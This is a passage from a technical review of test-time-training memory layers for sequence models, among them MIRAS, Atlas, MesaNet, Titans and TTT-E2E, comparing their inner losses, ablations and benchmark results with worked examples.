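Here q is an exponent, set to 4, not the query. ‖A‖_q measures the size of A, and the largest entries count for more as q rises. Behrouz and colleagues derive the rule from a penalty on the ℓq size of the memory, but the printed formula doesn't solve the penalized problem. If the memory is a single number, its ℓq size is its absolute value for every q, so the penalty is an ordinary squared one and the solution is proportional to the total A. The printed rule gives 1/A instead, so a total of 2 becomes a weight of 0.5 and a total of 4 becomes 0.25. It omits a step from the textbook solution, which raises each entry of A to a power before dividing. If the experiments used the rule as printed, Moneta's results are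 evidence for a particular way of rescaling weights and only weak evidence for the theory behind it.

### How the MIRAS models performed

Behrouz and colleagues trained models with 120 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They used 15 billion tokens for the two smallest sizes, 30 billion for the 760-million-parameter models and 100 billion for the largest. They took the results for competing models from the Titans paper instead of retraining them, and their main table has no row for Titans itself. Behrouz and colleagues later reported Titans results on the same tests in *ATLAS*, which allows a comparison of the new losses with squared error in a deep memory. The accuracy columns below average the eight question-answering and word-prediction tasks that the two papers share.

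| Model | Inner loss | Perplexity, 760M | Accuracy, 760M (%) | Perplexity, 1.3B | Accuracy, 1.3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Squared error, by attention | 25.21 | 48.7 | 18.53 | 52.3 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Squared error | 21.18 | 49.7 | 16.42 | 55.3 |
| Titans | Squared error | 20.04 | 51.6 | 15.60 | 56.8 |
| Moneta | Cubed error | 21.18 | 52.1 | 15.52 | 56.5 |
| Yaad | Huber | 20.99 | 52.4 | 15.18 | 56.3 |
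| Memora | Squared error | 22.28 | 51.5 | 15.90 | 55.8 |

Behrouz and colleagues report that all three of their models outperform all the baselines. This is nearly right for the largest size, where each has a lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than the transformer and the purely recurrent baselines. At 760 million parameters, though, Moneta only ties with Gated DeltaNet (a matrix memory with a forgetting gate), and Memora does worse.

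The comparison with Titans is less favorable to the new losses. Titans has the lowest perplexity in the table at 760 million parameters. At 1.3 billion, Yaad and Moneta have lower perplexity than Titans but slightly lower accuracy. On the hardest version of the hidden-information test, at 4,000 tokens, Titans scored 89.4% and the three MIRAS models scored between 67% and 71%. Titans also uses momentum, which the MIRAS models drop, so the gap may have nothing to do with the loss. Still, these results give a designer no clear reason to expect an improvement from switching from Titans to one of these models for its loss.

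The accuracy columns deserve less weight than the perplexity columns. Von Oswald and colleagues found that transformers trained to attend only to the four most recent tokens got competitive scores on many common-sense benchmarks. Six of the eight tasks averaged above are in their group of tasks that gain little from longer context, so a better memory would barely raise scores on those six.

Behrouz and colleagues also varied the exponents in Moneta, which is the most direct test of the loss. They tried the loss exponent p at 1, 1.5, 2, 2.8, 3, 3.2 and 4, with training contexts of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. The best value was 3 and the worst was 4, with no steady trend across the values, and performance changed with context length in almost the same way for every p. They then tried the retention exponent q at 2, 3, 4 and 5, and this did change how well the model handled longer contexts. They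 conclude that the retention term matters for managing the memory over long texts.

The theory did not predict that 3 would do best or that 4 would come last. The designer took a family of valid update rules from optimization theory and chose one by searching over training runs. So this part of the case for hand-specified losses depends on people running a procedure much like an outer loop over seven candidates.

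The ablation of Yaad more clearly separates the designer's contribution from that of training. Scores are the paper's average for language modeling, where higher is better.

| Version of Yaad | Score |
|---|---|
| Full model | 53.98 |
| Squared error only | 53.04 |
| Absolute error only | 52.86 |
| Huber loss with a threshold that ignores the token | 52.19 |
| Matrix memory | 51.57 |
| No retention term | 50.63 |

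In *It's All Connected*, a Huber loss with the same threshold for every token did worse than plain squared error, and it did better only when a trained gate set the threshold for each token. The gaps are one or two points and the table doesn't report variation between training runs, so the order of the middle rows could change. Even so, removing the retention term hurts performance about three and a half times as much as reverting to squared error. These results support a designer choosing the retention term carefully, and support a robust loss mainly when the outer loop can adjust it.

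### Atlas: a loss over many tokens

In *ATLAS*, Behrouz and colleagues leave the squared error alone and change which tokens it covers. They object that a memory that fits one token at a time stores individual tokens instead of their context. Their replacement, the Omega rule, minimizes a weighted sum over the last c tokens:

Σ γᵢ ‖M(kᵢ) − vᵢ‖², for i from t − c + 1 to t

The designer sets the window length c. Trained gates set each weight γᵢ between 0 and 1 based on the input, so the model can leave an irrelevant token out of the sum. With c = 1 and a matrix memory, the rule reduces to the delta rule.

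The two train times from the first section show what a window adds. Storing Paul's time moved Marta's from 7:10 to about 7:02 because their keys overlap. A window that includes both messages doesn't prevent this, since Marta's error is still zero when Paul's correction goes in. But at the next update, the sum includes Marta's new error of 7.5 minutes, and the memory starts to repair it. With the same step size and both weights at 1, the remaining error halves at each later update while both messages stay in the window, apart from any disturbance from new tokens. A memory that fits only the newest token would never correct Marta's time unless someone mentioned it again.

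Atlas also expands each key and query with products of its own entries (x₁², x₁x₂ and so on). These products raise the number of unrelated facts that a matrix memory can hold, without adding parameters to the projections.

Muon, the optimizer in Atlas, replaces the running total of gradients, which is a matrix, with an approximation of the nearest matrix that has the same strength in every direction it acts on. Strong and weak directions then receive steps of similar size. For a memory with one number, the nearest such matrix is just +1 or −1, so after a single token, gradients of 1 and 8 under squared error and of 0.75 and 48 under cubed error would all produce the same write. This suggests that the more an optimizer rescales gradients, the less the shape of the loss matters, though Behrouz and colleagues don't discuss this.

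With 1.3 billion parameters, Atlas reached a perplexity of 14.97 and an average accuracy of 57.6%, compared with 15.60 and 56.8% for Titans. At 760 million parameters, the perplexities were 18.92 for Atlas and 20.04 for Titans. On the long-context test BABILong, the two did about equally well up to a million tokens, but at ten million Titans' accuracy dropped while Atlas's stayed above 80%. Transformers remained well ahead at recalling specific facts from the input text, averaging 53.6% against 43.7% for Atlas and 42.3% for Titans.

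An ablation on the 760-million-parameter model shows which of the changes helped. The perplexities here average two test sets.

| Version of Atlas | Perplexity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 19.97 | 52.77 |
| Gradient descent instead of Muon | 19.65 | 52.56 |
| Matrix memory | 21.03 | 49.74 |
| Window of one token | 21.98 | 49.26 |
| No products of key entries | 22.14 | 50.57 |

The window improves perplexity by about 2 points and accuracy by about 3.5 points. This is the clearest gain from a hand-specified loss in this line of work, and it comes from choosing which tokens the loss covers. Muon's contribution is doubtful, although the table's caption describes every component as helping. Replacing Muon with gradient descent slightly improved perplexity and slightly lowered accuracy.

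### MesaNet: solving the loss exactly

Von Oswald and colleagues take a different route with the same squared error. A TTT layer takes one gradient step per token and moves on, but their Mesa layer finds the matrix that minimizes the total squared error over every token so far, plus a small penalty on the matrix's size. This is possible with a fixed amount of storage because the total is a quadratic function of W. The layer needs only two running sums, with forgetting:

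G = Σ v kᵀ and H = Σ k kᵀ

The layer answers a query q with G(H + Λ)⁻¹q, where Λ is the size penalty, a fixed diagonal matrix. G alone is the Hebbian memory. H records how the keys overlap, and multiplying by its inverse removes the interference. With Marta's and Paul's keys, the layer would return both 7:10 and 6:20, apart from a small error due to Λ.

Inverting a matrix for every token would be slow, so the layer uses the conjugate gradient method, which approaches the solution in steps and can stop early. With no steps, the layer is gated linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues trained with 30 steps. At test time, stopping once the error was small enough matched the performance of 30 steps with about 9 on average. The layer still needs many times the arithmetic of linear attention, though its measured training and generation speeds were competitive with those of other recurrent models.

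A better solver makes the choice of loss more important, because it brings the memory closer to whatever the loss favors. Suppose the layer reads that Marta's train arrives at 6:40 and later that it arrives at 7:10. Without forgetting, the matrix with the least total squared error returns the average, 6:55, which neither message gave. If the forgetting gate halves the weight of the older message, the answer is 7:00. The delta rule with a step size of 1/2 returns 7:10, because it fits only the newest message and closes the gap completely. The optimal memory is worse here because its loss weights old and new facts equally. An earlier version of the Mesa layer could not train with forgetting gates, and its perplexity was about 3.2 points (roughly 23%) higher at 400 million parameters.

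Von Oswald and colleagues trained their own baselines with the same surrounding network, tokenizer, data and number of parameters as MesaNet, and tuned the learning rate for each model. At 1 billion parameters and 50 billion training tokens, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 11.49 for MesaNet, 11.58 for Gated DeltaNet and 11.73 for DeltaNet. On recall of facts from the context, MesaNet scored 41.8%, DeltaNet 40.5% and the transformer 52.3%. MesaNet's recall lead over the next recurrent model was larger at 400 million parameters, 39.3% against 36.5%. So solving the regression exactly helped, but by much less than a reader might expect from the gaps in the MIRAS and Atlas tables.

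Part of the difference may lie in how researchers handled the baselines. Von Oswald and colleagues criticize the Titans and Atlas papers for using a single learning rate for every model, which can favor the new design. They add that the Atlas paper reused baseline results from work that used a different tokenizer. Perplexity is an average per token, so splitting the same text differently changes the score. *It's All Connected* takes its baselines from the Titans paper, so it has the same learning-rate problem.

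The transformer results suggest the same thing. In the MIRAS table, the transformer's perplexity is about 2 points worse than Gated DeltaNet's at the largest size. In the controlled comparison, MesaNet beat Gated DeltaNet slightly and only matched the transformer on average. The datasets and model sizes differ, so this doesn't prove that the MIRAS transformer was poorly tuned, but it is a reason to doubt the large margins over transformers.

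### An independent reimplementation of Titans

Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt Titans from its description because Google had not released the code. They found that the original paper left several details open, such as the number of attention heads and whether the model should predict from all chunks or only the last. They tested small models, with sequences of 128 to 512 tokens, on filling in missing words, recommending films and forecasting temperatures.

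The model did better with the memory than without it in each comparison. In the film test, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.34 with attention alone and 0.44 with the memory, where a higher score means the correct film appeared nearer the top of the list. But BERT4Rec, an established recommendation model, scored 0.45. Accuracy at predicting missing words was 5.5% with the memory, 5.2% without it and 5.6% for an ordinary transformer that used the same amount of compute. Di Nepi and colleagues attribute the shortfalls mostly to cutting the input into chunks.

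Their last experiment bears most directly on the inner loss. They froze the rest of the model and trained only the memory on new text, using the squared error between recalled and stored values. Over 50 passes, accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place, and after that it slowly got worse. One explanation they offer is a mismatch between the changing memory and the frozen key and value projections.

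This test is harsher than the conditions Titans was built for, because the outer loop prepares the memory to read each text once, and the models were far smaller than those in the MIRAS experiments. Di Nepi and colleagues also tested only squared error, so their results don't show how cubed error, the Huber loss or Memora's retention term would perform. But if the mismatch explains the result, a sensible hand-written loss isn't enough. Reducing that loss improves predictions only when the projections, which the outer loop sets, supply targets worth storing.

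## The case for learning the inner task

Sun and colleagues want ordinary training to choose what the memory learns. They argued for this in a 2023 paper on image recognition, before they had tried it on language. That paper, which has the same main title as the 2024 paper on TTT layers, explains why a task that a person designs may be the wrong one to train on at test time.

### Why a hand-made task may not help

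Test-time training began as a way to adapt a finished model to unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a model that classifies photos receives one taken in fog. The photo has no label, so the model can't train on classification, but it can train on a self-supervised task, which takes its targets from the input itself. For example, it could hide parts of the photo and learn to fill them in. The hope is that features that help fill in the gaps also help with classification.

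Sun and colleagues call two tasks aligned if improvement on one carries over to the other. They describe the search for aligned tasks as "an art" that combines ingenuity with trial and error. Because they think ingenuity doesn't scale with data and compute but training does, they use training to find the task.

A misaligned task can make a model worse at its main task as well as waste effort. For this reason, *PointMAC* (2025), a system that completes partial 3D scans, lets training set the weights of its two hand-made auxiliary tasks. *Mela* (2026), which presents a memory architecture, similarly argues against making a memory reconstruct its raw input, because the memory would concentrate on surface details. In the thread about Marta's train, a memory that had to reproduce whole messages would use part of its limited capacity on greetings and spelling, and doing so would lower its loss.

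### The 2023 design

The 2023 model has a shared part f, whose weights W change at test time, and two heads that use the output of f. The decoder g reconstructs the input, and the head h performs the main task. For an input with n tokens, the inner loop reduces

ℓ(W) = (1/2n) Σ ‖g(f(φ(xᵢ); W)) − xᵢ‖²

The function φ transforms each token before f processes it. In earlier work, φ was usually designed by hand, for example to add noise or mask random patches. After T gradient steps, h predicts from f(ψ(xᵢ); W_T), where ψ is a separate transformation for the main task.

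The outer loop trains g, h, φ, ψ and the starting weights W₀ to reduce the error of that final prediction. Of these, φ and g affect the prediction only through the inner loop's updates to W, so the outer loop in effect trains them to make those updates useful.

The target in this loss is the token itself, but training can still choose which parts of the token reach the memory, because the decoder controls this. In the earlier one-number memory, with the token (1, 2), a key of 1, a step size of 1 and W starting at 0, a decoder that multiplies W by (0, 1) gives the reconstruction (0, W). The loss is ½[(0 − 1)² + (W − 2)²], its gradient at 0 is −2, and W moves to 2. If the decoder multiplies by (1, −1) instead, the reconstruction is (W, −W), the gradient at 0 is 1, and W moves to −1. In the TTT layer, θ_V = (0, 1) and θ_V = (1, −1) gave the same token these same values, 2 and −1.

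The match holds only for the first step from zero. With repeated small steps, the second decoder would bring W to −0.5, while the TTT layer would bring it to −1. In the general linear case, with a step size of 1, the first step sets W to the average of (θ_g x)(θ_φ x)ᵀ over the tokens. This is linear attention, with the decoder's matrix θ_g as the value projection. The 2024 layer dropped the decoder and applied a trained projection to the target directly.

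Sun and colleagues tested their method, MTTT (M for "meta"), by using it to replace the attention layers of a standard image classifier. The part that changes at test time is a matrix in MTTT-Linear and a two-layer network in MTTT-MLP. They used ImageNet, a collection of labeled photos, and either cut each photo into 196 patches or treated each of its 50,176 pixels as a token. The pixel models had about 6 million parameters, and the patch models had more than 22 million.

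| Layer | Accuracy on patches (%) | Accuracy on pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | 76.5 | Did not fit in memory |
| Linear attention | 73.0 | 49.9 |
| MTTT-Linear | 72.8 | 50.0 |
| MTTT-MLP, one step | 74.6 | 61.9 |
| MTTT-MLP, four steps on a quarter of the tokens each | | 65.2 |

MTTT-Linear matches linear attention almost exactly, as expected from the math. MTTT-MLP does much better on pixels, where the inner loop has far more tokens to learn from. The model in the last row gains another 3.3 points with the same amount of computation, because four steps, each on a quarter of the tokens, process as many tokens as one step on all of them. Splitting the tokens this way did not help on patches.

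None of these rows compares a learned task with a hand-made one. Linear attention also has trained projections, and MTTT-MLP outperforms MTTT-Linear because its memory is more expressive, since both learn their tasks. The ablation tests two other parts of MTTT-MLP, normalizing the decoder's output and training W₀. Together they raised accuracy on patches from 72.9% to 74.6%, but every version had a trained φ and g. The case for learning the task therefore rests on the argument about ingenuity and on good overall results. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that their mostly learned objective makes the inner loop "less interpretable but more practical" than in earlier work, where transformers simulate a known kind of regression.

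### When training can reach the target

A learned target also requires the hand-written part of the loss to let the outer loop train θ_V. Han, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *ViT3*, a study of TTT layers for images, that some losses prevent this training at all.

The outer loop can train θ_V only through the write, because θ_V appears nowhere except in the inner loss. For the one-number memory, let y = Wk be the memory's output and v = θ_V · x the value. One update gives W₁ = W₀ − ηk ∂ℓ/∂y, so the effect of θ_V on the new memory is

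∂W₁/∂θ_V = −ηk (∂²ℓ/∂y∂v) x

The term in brackets is the mixed second derivative of the loss. It measures how much the write changes when the target changes. If it is zero, a slightly different target would produce the same write and the same prediction, so the outer loss provides no gradient for learning the target.

For squared error, ∂ℓ/∂y is 2(y − v), and its derivative with respect to v is −2 for any y and v. With k = 1 and η = 0.25, the effect of θ_V on the memory is 0.5 × (1, 2) = (0.5, 1), the slope that moved the target from 2 to 3 in the earlier example.

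For absolute error (ℓ1), ∂ℓ/∂y is either +1 or −1, so the first write takes the memory from 0 to 0.25 whether the target is 2 or 3. The mixed derivative is zero except where y equals v, where it doesn't exist. So θ_V gets no gradient and remains a random projection, though weight decay may shrink it. Lower layers get no gradient through the target either, because that gradient is multiplied by the same zero derivative, so they aren't trained to improve the target by changing the token x. Training can still change the target as a side effect when it updates those layers for other reasons.

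Han and colleagues put TTT layers with a two-layer memory into DeiT, a standard image classifier, and trained the model with different inner losses. The derivatives below omit the constant by which they divide each loss, because it doesn't affect which entries are zero.

| Inner loss | Mixed derivative, error 0.5 | Mixed derivative, error 4 | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | −2 | −2 | 79.2 |
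| Dot product | −2 | −2 | 78.9 |
| Smooth ℓ1 (half the squared error up to 1, linear beyond) | −1 | 0 | 78.1 |
| Absolute error | 0 | 0 | 76.5 |

The ranking fits the explanation. The table also comes close to an ablation missing from the work on TTT layers, training everything except θ_V. The absolute-error model in effect does this, and it scores 2.7 points below the squared-error model. Some of the gap may have another cause, since absolute error also makes the memory write the same amount for large and small mistakes. The model with an untrained target still reaches 76.5%, because the outer loop can train the keys, queries, starting weights and the rest of the network without any signal through the target.

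By this condition, the smoothing in MIRAS restores the training signal when the memory is nearly right but leaves very little of it when the memory's error is large. If the smooth replacement for the sign function is tanh(y − v), for example, the size of the mixed derivative is about 0.79 for an error of 0.5, 0.07 for an error of 2, and 0.001 for an error of 4.

Yaad's Huber loss has the same gap. Beyond the threshold, a token's write depends only on the sign of the error. Unless a smooth function replaces the sign there too, the outer loop can learn from that token how much to write but not what to write. With Moneta's cubed error, by contrast, the tokens with the largest errors have the most influence on θ_V, because the mixed derivative is −6 times the size of the error (−3 for an error of 0.5, −24 for an error of 4). A designer who picks a loss for its robustness to outliers therefore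 also affects which tokens the model learns from when it learns what to store.

### A trained network as the loss

In all these models the trained projections sit inside a fixed formula. The outer loop could also train the formula. A small family of losses shows what this would add:

ℓ(y, v) = a y² − b y v, with a and b trained

With a = 1 and b = 2, this loss is squared error without its v² term, which has no effect on the write. With a = 0 and b = 2, it is the dot-product loss behind the Hebbian rule. Training b would add nothing, because b only rescales the value, which θ_V can already do. Training a would add something new, because a controls how much the write accounts for what the memory already returns.

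The evidence suggests that even a matters little in practice. Han and colleagues' two losses differ in this way, and their accuracies are 0.3 points apart. In *Modular TTT*, Tang, Qin and colleagues (2026) split the update rule into components and tested them systematically. They also found that squared error and the inner-product loss perform similarly, while weight decay and a small initial step size improve results. These results don't rule out gains from a richer learned loss, because a neural network could represent losses far outside this family, such as one that treats errors above and below the target differently.

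Researchers first tried learned losses outside sequence memories, particularly in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Evolved Policy Gradients (2018) uses a trained network as the agent's loss. Its outer loop trains agents with many slightly different versions of that network and moves towards the versions whose agents earn more reward, so it doesn't need gradients of gradients. *Meta-Learning via Learned Loss*, by Sarah Bechtle and colleagues, trains a loss network by differentiating through the learner's update, the same way the outer loop of a TTT layer trains the projections.

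*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) went further and learned an entire update rule, including what the agent should predict and how it should learn from the prediction. Researchers usually choose the prediction themselves, most often a value function, which estimates future reward. In 2025, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues published another learned rule in *Nature*, in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They found that its predictions identify important features of upcoming events, including large rewards and how random the agent's later choices will be. They suggest that automated methods may lead the design of reinforcement learning algorithms in the future.

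How such a rule compares with sequence memories depends on which part of it is trained. A rule can generate its own targets while a fixed distance, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predictions are from them. This would be a larger version of the TTT layer's design, with a trained network in place of the matrix θ_V. A rule that also learned how to measure the error would go beyond the TTT, Titans and MIRAS models.

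The results in reinforcement learning may not carry over. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, note that reinforcement learning researchers often borrow algorithms from other kinds of machine learning, although those algorithms suit the field poorly. That leaves more room for improvement than there may be in a memory that already trains its targets. They also point to a severe lack of comparisons between the different ways of learning an algorithm. Some researchers have trained one function inside an update rule, studied what it had learned, and then written a closed-form rule based on it.

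Sequence models have their own tradition of learned updates, which use no loss. In a fast weight programmer, for example, the slow network can output the fast weights directly. Sun and colleagues prefer an explicit loss because it makes the inner loop resemble ordinary training, so techniques from ordinary training tend to work there. One of these techniques, taking four smaller steps, improved their results on pixels.

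### What holds large sequence models back

Training the projections is already expensive, and a trained loss would add to each of the costs.

One drawback of a loss network is that it would add its own forward and backward computations for every token the memory reads. By Han and colleagues' count, a memory that makes one pass over its data already does about four times the work of an ordinary layer with the same shape. It computes its outputs for the keys, propagates the errors backwards, which takes about twice as much work, and then computes its outputs for the queries. During development, the outer loop must also differentiate through all of these steps.

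Storage was a harder limit at first. For a memory with one million weights and a text of 2,000 tokens, storing a copy of the weights for every token takes two billion numbers, or about 8 gigabytes, for one layer and one sequence. Sun and colleagues didn't try language modeling in 2023 because their software saved all these copies. Even on images, MTTT-Linear needed only about a tenth more arithmetic than linear attention but ran half as fast. Checkpointing solved most of the storage problem in the 2024 layer.

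They also suggested removing the problem by training the outer loop without gradients, testing small random changes to θ and moving towards those that help. This outer loop would not need the saved copies. Strictly, it would not need a nonzero mixed derivative either, because a large enough change to θ_V can flip the sign of an error. But each random trial gives much less information than a gradient, and a language model has a great many parameters.

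Training can also become unstable. In the one-number memory, each update multiplies the influence of the starting weights by 1 − 2ηk². This factor was 0.5, so the influence faded. With a step size of 1 and a key of 1.2, the factor is −1.88, so ten updates magnify a small change in W₀ more than 500 times. The outer loop's gradients grow with it.

Han and colleagues saw something similar when they let the memory make several passes over each image. Three passes raised accuracy from 78.9% to 79.2% but cut speed by 40%. With four passes, training diverged after reaching 57.0% at best. Deeper memories also lowered accuracy, from 79.1% with a single matrix to 78.9% with two layers and 77.5% with three. They attributed this partly to the outer loop's difficulty finding good starting weights for a deep memory. A deep loss network would add more trained layers to the same chain of gradients.

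The remaining drawback affects what the model learns as well as how long learning takes. The outer loop selects inner tasks that are useful on its training sequences, which may be shorter than the sequences the model meets later. In the earlier example, an outer loop that trains only θ_V sets the target to 6, which is optimal when the token appears once because a single update then gives an output of 3. In a longer text that repeats the token four times, the memory reaches 5.6. If the training sequences had contained four copies, the optimal target would have been 3.2, which gives 3 after four copies but only 1.6 after one.

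Longer training sequences would reduce this bias, but they require more storage. A common compromise is truncated backpropagation, which carries the fast weights from one segment of a sequence to the next but doesn't send gradients back across the boundary. The outer loop then gets no direct signal when something stored in one segment is useful in a later one.

*Less is More* (2026) studies a similar tradeoff in choosing how much of each kind of text to train a model on. A mixture's quality becomes clear only after training on it for some time, and the paper argues for adjusting the mixture less often and judging it over a longer horizon. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) instead addresses the horizon by changing the outer objective, adding supervision during training on whether the model can use the memory's contents later in the text. The inner loop is unchanged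 and needs no labels after release.

### Sequence memories in 2026

Sequence memories published up to October 2026 seem rarely, if ever, to use a trained network as the inner loss. New designs still use a fixed error measure and train the components around it. *ParaTTT* (2026), a layer with a deep memory, uses half the squared error between the recalled and stored values, and trains the starting weights, a decay gate and a separate step size for each layer of the memory. *GradMem* (2026) writes a text into a small set of memory tokens in at most five gradient steps on a fixed reconstruction loss. The outer loop trains the starting memory and the model, and the same reconstruction loss is used for question answering and language modeling. *Mela* criticizes raw reconstruction and replaces it with a standard loss on keys and values, with the Huber and ℓp losses as alternatives a designer can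 choose.

*METTA* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes the outer loop of a TTT layer as learning "how to construct a useful self-supervised update rule". This is accurate if "construct" means learning the values that fill in a hand-written formula.

*Test-Time Meta-Adaptation with Self-Synthesis* (2026) comes closer to a learned loss, though its model adapts to a task rather than to a long text. The model writes practice examples for the task, and a trained scorer gives each one a weight. The inner loop minimizes the weighted sum of a fixed supervised loss, and the outer loop trains the model and the scorer so that the adapted model does well on the task. The scorer can effectively remove an example by giving it a weight near zero, much as the gates in Atlas can leave a token out of its window, but neither the scorer nor the gates can change what counts as an error on the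 examples that remain.

Some researchers now object to the learned task for a different reason. Before release, the outer loop learns one general criterion for what to store, but users want different things stored. In *Tell Me What To Learn* (2026), the update rule takes a plain-language instruction along with each document. One reader of the thread about Marta's train could tell the memory to keep travel times and ignore the restaurant discussion, while another could ask for the reverse. The outer loop still trains the rule that carries out the instruction, but the user partly decides what the memory learns from each document.

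Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, object to methods that add fast weights to an existing language model and train them to match a learned value. They argue that this value is only a local proxy, with no direct tie to the signal that trains language models. *DeltaTTT* (2026) lists several recent methods that take their targets from elsewhere. In one of them, TTCD, a teacher that sees a long stretch of text supervises the fast weights of a student that sees a short one. Another, *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), drops the separate target and has the inner loop minimize the next-token loss.

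## The case for using the training loss as the inner loss

A memory can also use the network's ordinary training loss as its inner loss. Ordinary training has the network predict each next token, and a released model can keep training this way on any text it reads. Dynamic evaluation, an earlier method, did this at test time. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, by Arnuv Tandon, Karan Dalal and colleagues, adds an outer loop that prepares the model for this continued training. The method is called TTT-E2E (E2E for "end-to-end") because both loops minimize the loss at the end of the network. Yu Sun, the first author of the two papers on TTT layers, led the project.

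### How TTT-E2E reads a text

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

ℓₜ(W) = −log p(xₜ | earlier tokens; W)

Suppose a model with a single weight W has to predict how a sender signs off. It gives "Cheers" the probability σ(W) and "Regards" the rest, so each gets 50% when W is 0. If the message ends with "Cheers", the gradient of the training loss is −0.5, and one update with a learning rate of 1 moves W to 0.5 and the probability of "Cheers" to 62%. A second "Cheers" raises it to 71%. The designer doesn't have to choose a key, a value or a target, because the next word of the text is the target.

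The real model is a transformer whose attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens. Each of its blocks has an attention layer and an MLP, a feed-forward network that processes one token at a time. The model reads 1,000 tokens with its current weights, averages its prediction losses, and backpropagates the average from the output through the top quarter of its blocks. It then takes one gradient step on an MLP in each of those blocks and reads the next 1,000 tokens with the new weights. All other weights stay frozen. Updating the attention layers as well made the outer loop unstable. Each updated block also has a second, frozen MLP to protect what the model learned before release. The 760-million-parameter model has 88 million fast weights.

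The outer loop trains the starting weights W₀ and the frozen layers to minimize

L(W₀) = average over t of ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

Each prediction in this average uses weights updated on earlier text but not yet on the token being predicted. Dynamic evaluation instead trains W₀ on the average of ℓₜ(W₀), as if the weights would never change after release. Tandon and colleagues compared the two on a tiny transformer with no attention, which can remember earlier tokens only through its updates. With ordinary starting weights, updating at test time was only slightly better than having no memory. With starting weights trained for the updates, updating did almost as well as a transformer with full attention. The inner loss and the update were the same, so the difference came from the outer loop.

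### What the next-token loss improved

The most direct test of the inner loss changes a TTT layer with keys and values step by step into TTT-E2E. The models have 760 million parameters and process 8,000 tokens at a time. The perplexities are calculated from the reported losses.

| Version | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 2.827 | 16.90 |
| Key-value memory in every block | 2.818 | 16.74 |
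| The same, with a simpler way of reading the memory | 2.819 | 16.76 |
| Next-token loss, small memory in every block | 2.806 | 16.54 |
| Next-token loss, larger memory in the top quarter (TTT-E2E) | 2.805 | 16.53 |

Replacing the key-value loss with the next-token loss lowers the model's loss by 0.013, which is more than the 0.009 that the key-value memory gained over attention alone. Tandon and colleagues treat differences of 0.001 as noise. The key-value loss measures only whether a memory returned the stored value. In TTT-E2E, the error reaches each memory through all the layers above it, so it reflects how the memory's output affected the prediction.

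The main experiments used models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 164 billion tokens of web text, 8,000 tokens at a time. Separate copies were then fine-tuned on books at lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The six baselines were full attention, sliding-window attention, a mixture of the two, Mamba 2, Gated DeltaNet and a key-value TTT layer. As the context grew, TTT-E2E kept the same advantage in loss over full attention, while the other methods fell further behind full attention. TTT-E2E also processed a 128,000-token text 2.7 times faster than full attention, because its computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text.

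The model's advantage over full attention already appears in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, when the two models perform the same computation with different weights. Tandon and colleagues' explanation is that a frozen transformer needs weights that suit every position in a long text, while W₀ only has to suit the opening, because updates will replace it. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026), which proposes a different way of adapting to context, notes from the same curves that the gap stays roughly constant over the first 8,000 tokens. So the updates seem to preserve a lead that the outer loop created, and there is little sign in the curves that the model pulls further ahead as it trains on more of the text.

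The results on recall are much weaker. In one test, the model has to find a passkey hidden in unrelated text. The last row of the table is calculated as the share of the text that fits in an 8,000-token window.

| Length of text (tokens) | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| TTT-E2E | 100% | 46% | 24% | 13% | 6% |
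| Sliding-window attention, no memory | 100% | 50% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| Share of text inside the window | 100% | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% |

TTT-E2E finds the passkey about as often as the passkey would happen to lie within its attention window, so the fast weights appear to contribute nothing on this test. The key-value TTT layer did no better, at 43% for 16,000 tokens and 1% for 128,000. Tandon and colleagues expected poor recall, since compression drops details that look irrelevant and a random passkey has almost nothing to do with the surrounding text. They designed the method to predict text well without remembering everything. But a user who asks when Marta's train gets in needs that detail, and a lower average loss doesn't guarantee that the model can recall it.

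The TTT-E2E paper calls training time a significant limitation. At 8,000 tokens, where developers do most of their pretraining, TTT-E2E trains 3.4 times slower than full attention, largely because it needs gradients of gradients and the fastest attention software doesn't support them. At 128,000 tokens it trains 1.2 times faster. The paper suggests starting from an ordinary pretrained transformer and using the slower procedure only for the last part of training, but doesn't test this. The largest model tested is also small by current standards. The lead over full attention shrank as models grew to about 760 million parameters, then nearly leveled off. The paper expects the small remaining decline to disappear at larger sizes.

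### A next-token target inside each layer

Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, also object to key-value losses but keep the loss inside each layer. They argue that a memory whose key and value come from the same token learns to reproduce that token, whereas the model has to predict what follows it.

If "Ana Ruiz" appears once in a document and "Ana" appears again later, the second "Ana" retrieves what the memory stored under the key for the first. That is "Ana" if the memory reconstructs its input, and "Ruiz" if its target is the next token. Feng and colleagues prove a version of this for the logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability. Their result assumes a step size of 0.1, embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) of length one that overlap by at most 0.01, and perfectly matching keys for the two "Ana"s. Under these conditions,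 the next-token target raises the logit of "Ruiz" by 0.1, while the reconstruction target changes it by at most 0.001.

The proof assumes that the reconstruction target is the token's own embedding, which describes a weaker memory than most in the earlier sections. The small convolutions in Titans, for example, let a trained key mix in the previous token. When "Ruiz" arrives, such a memory could store it under a key that contains "Ana", and would pass the same test. The proof also assumes that the rest of the document contributes nothing on average, which rules out interference.

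In practice, Feng and colleagues don't use the next token itself. Their target is a trained mixture of the embeddings of nearby future tokens, passed through a trained projection:

v = θ_V · Conv(x₀)

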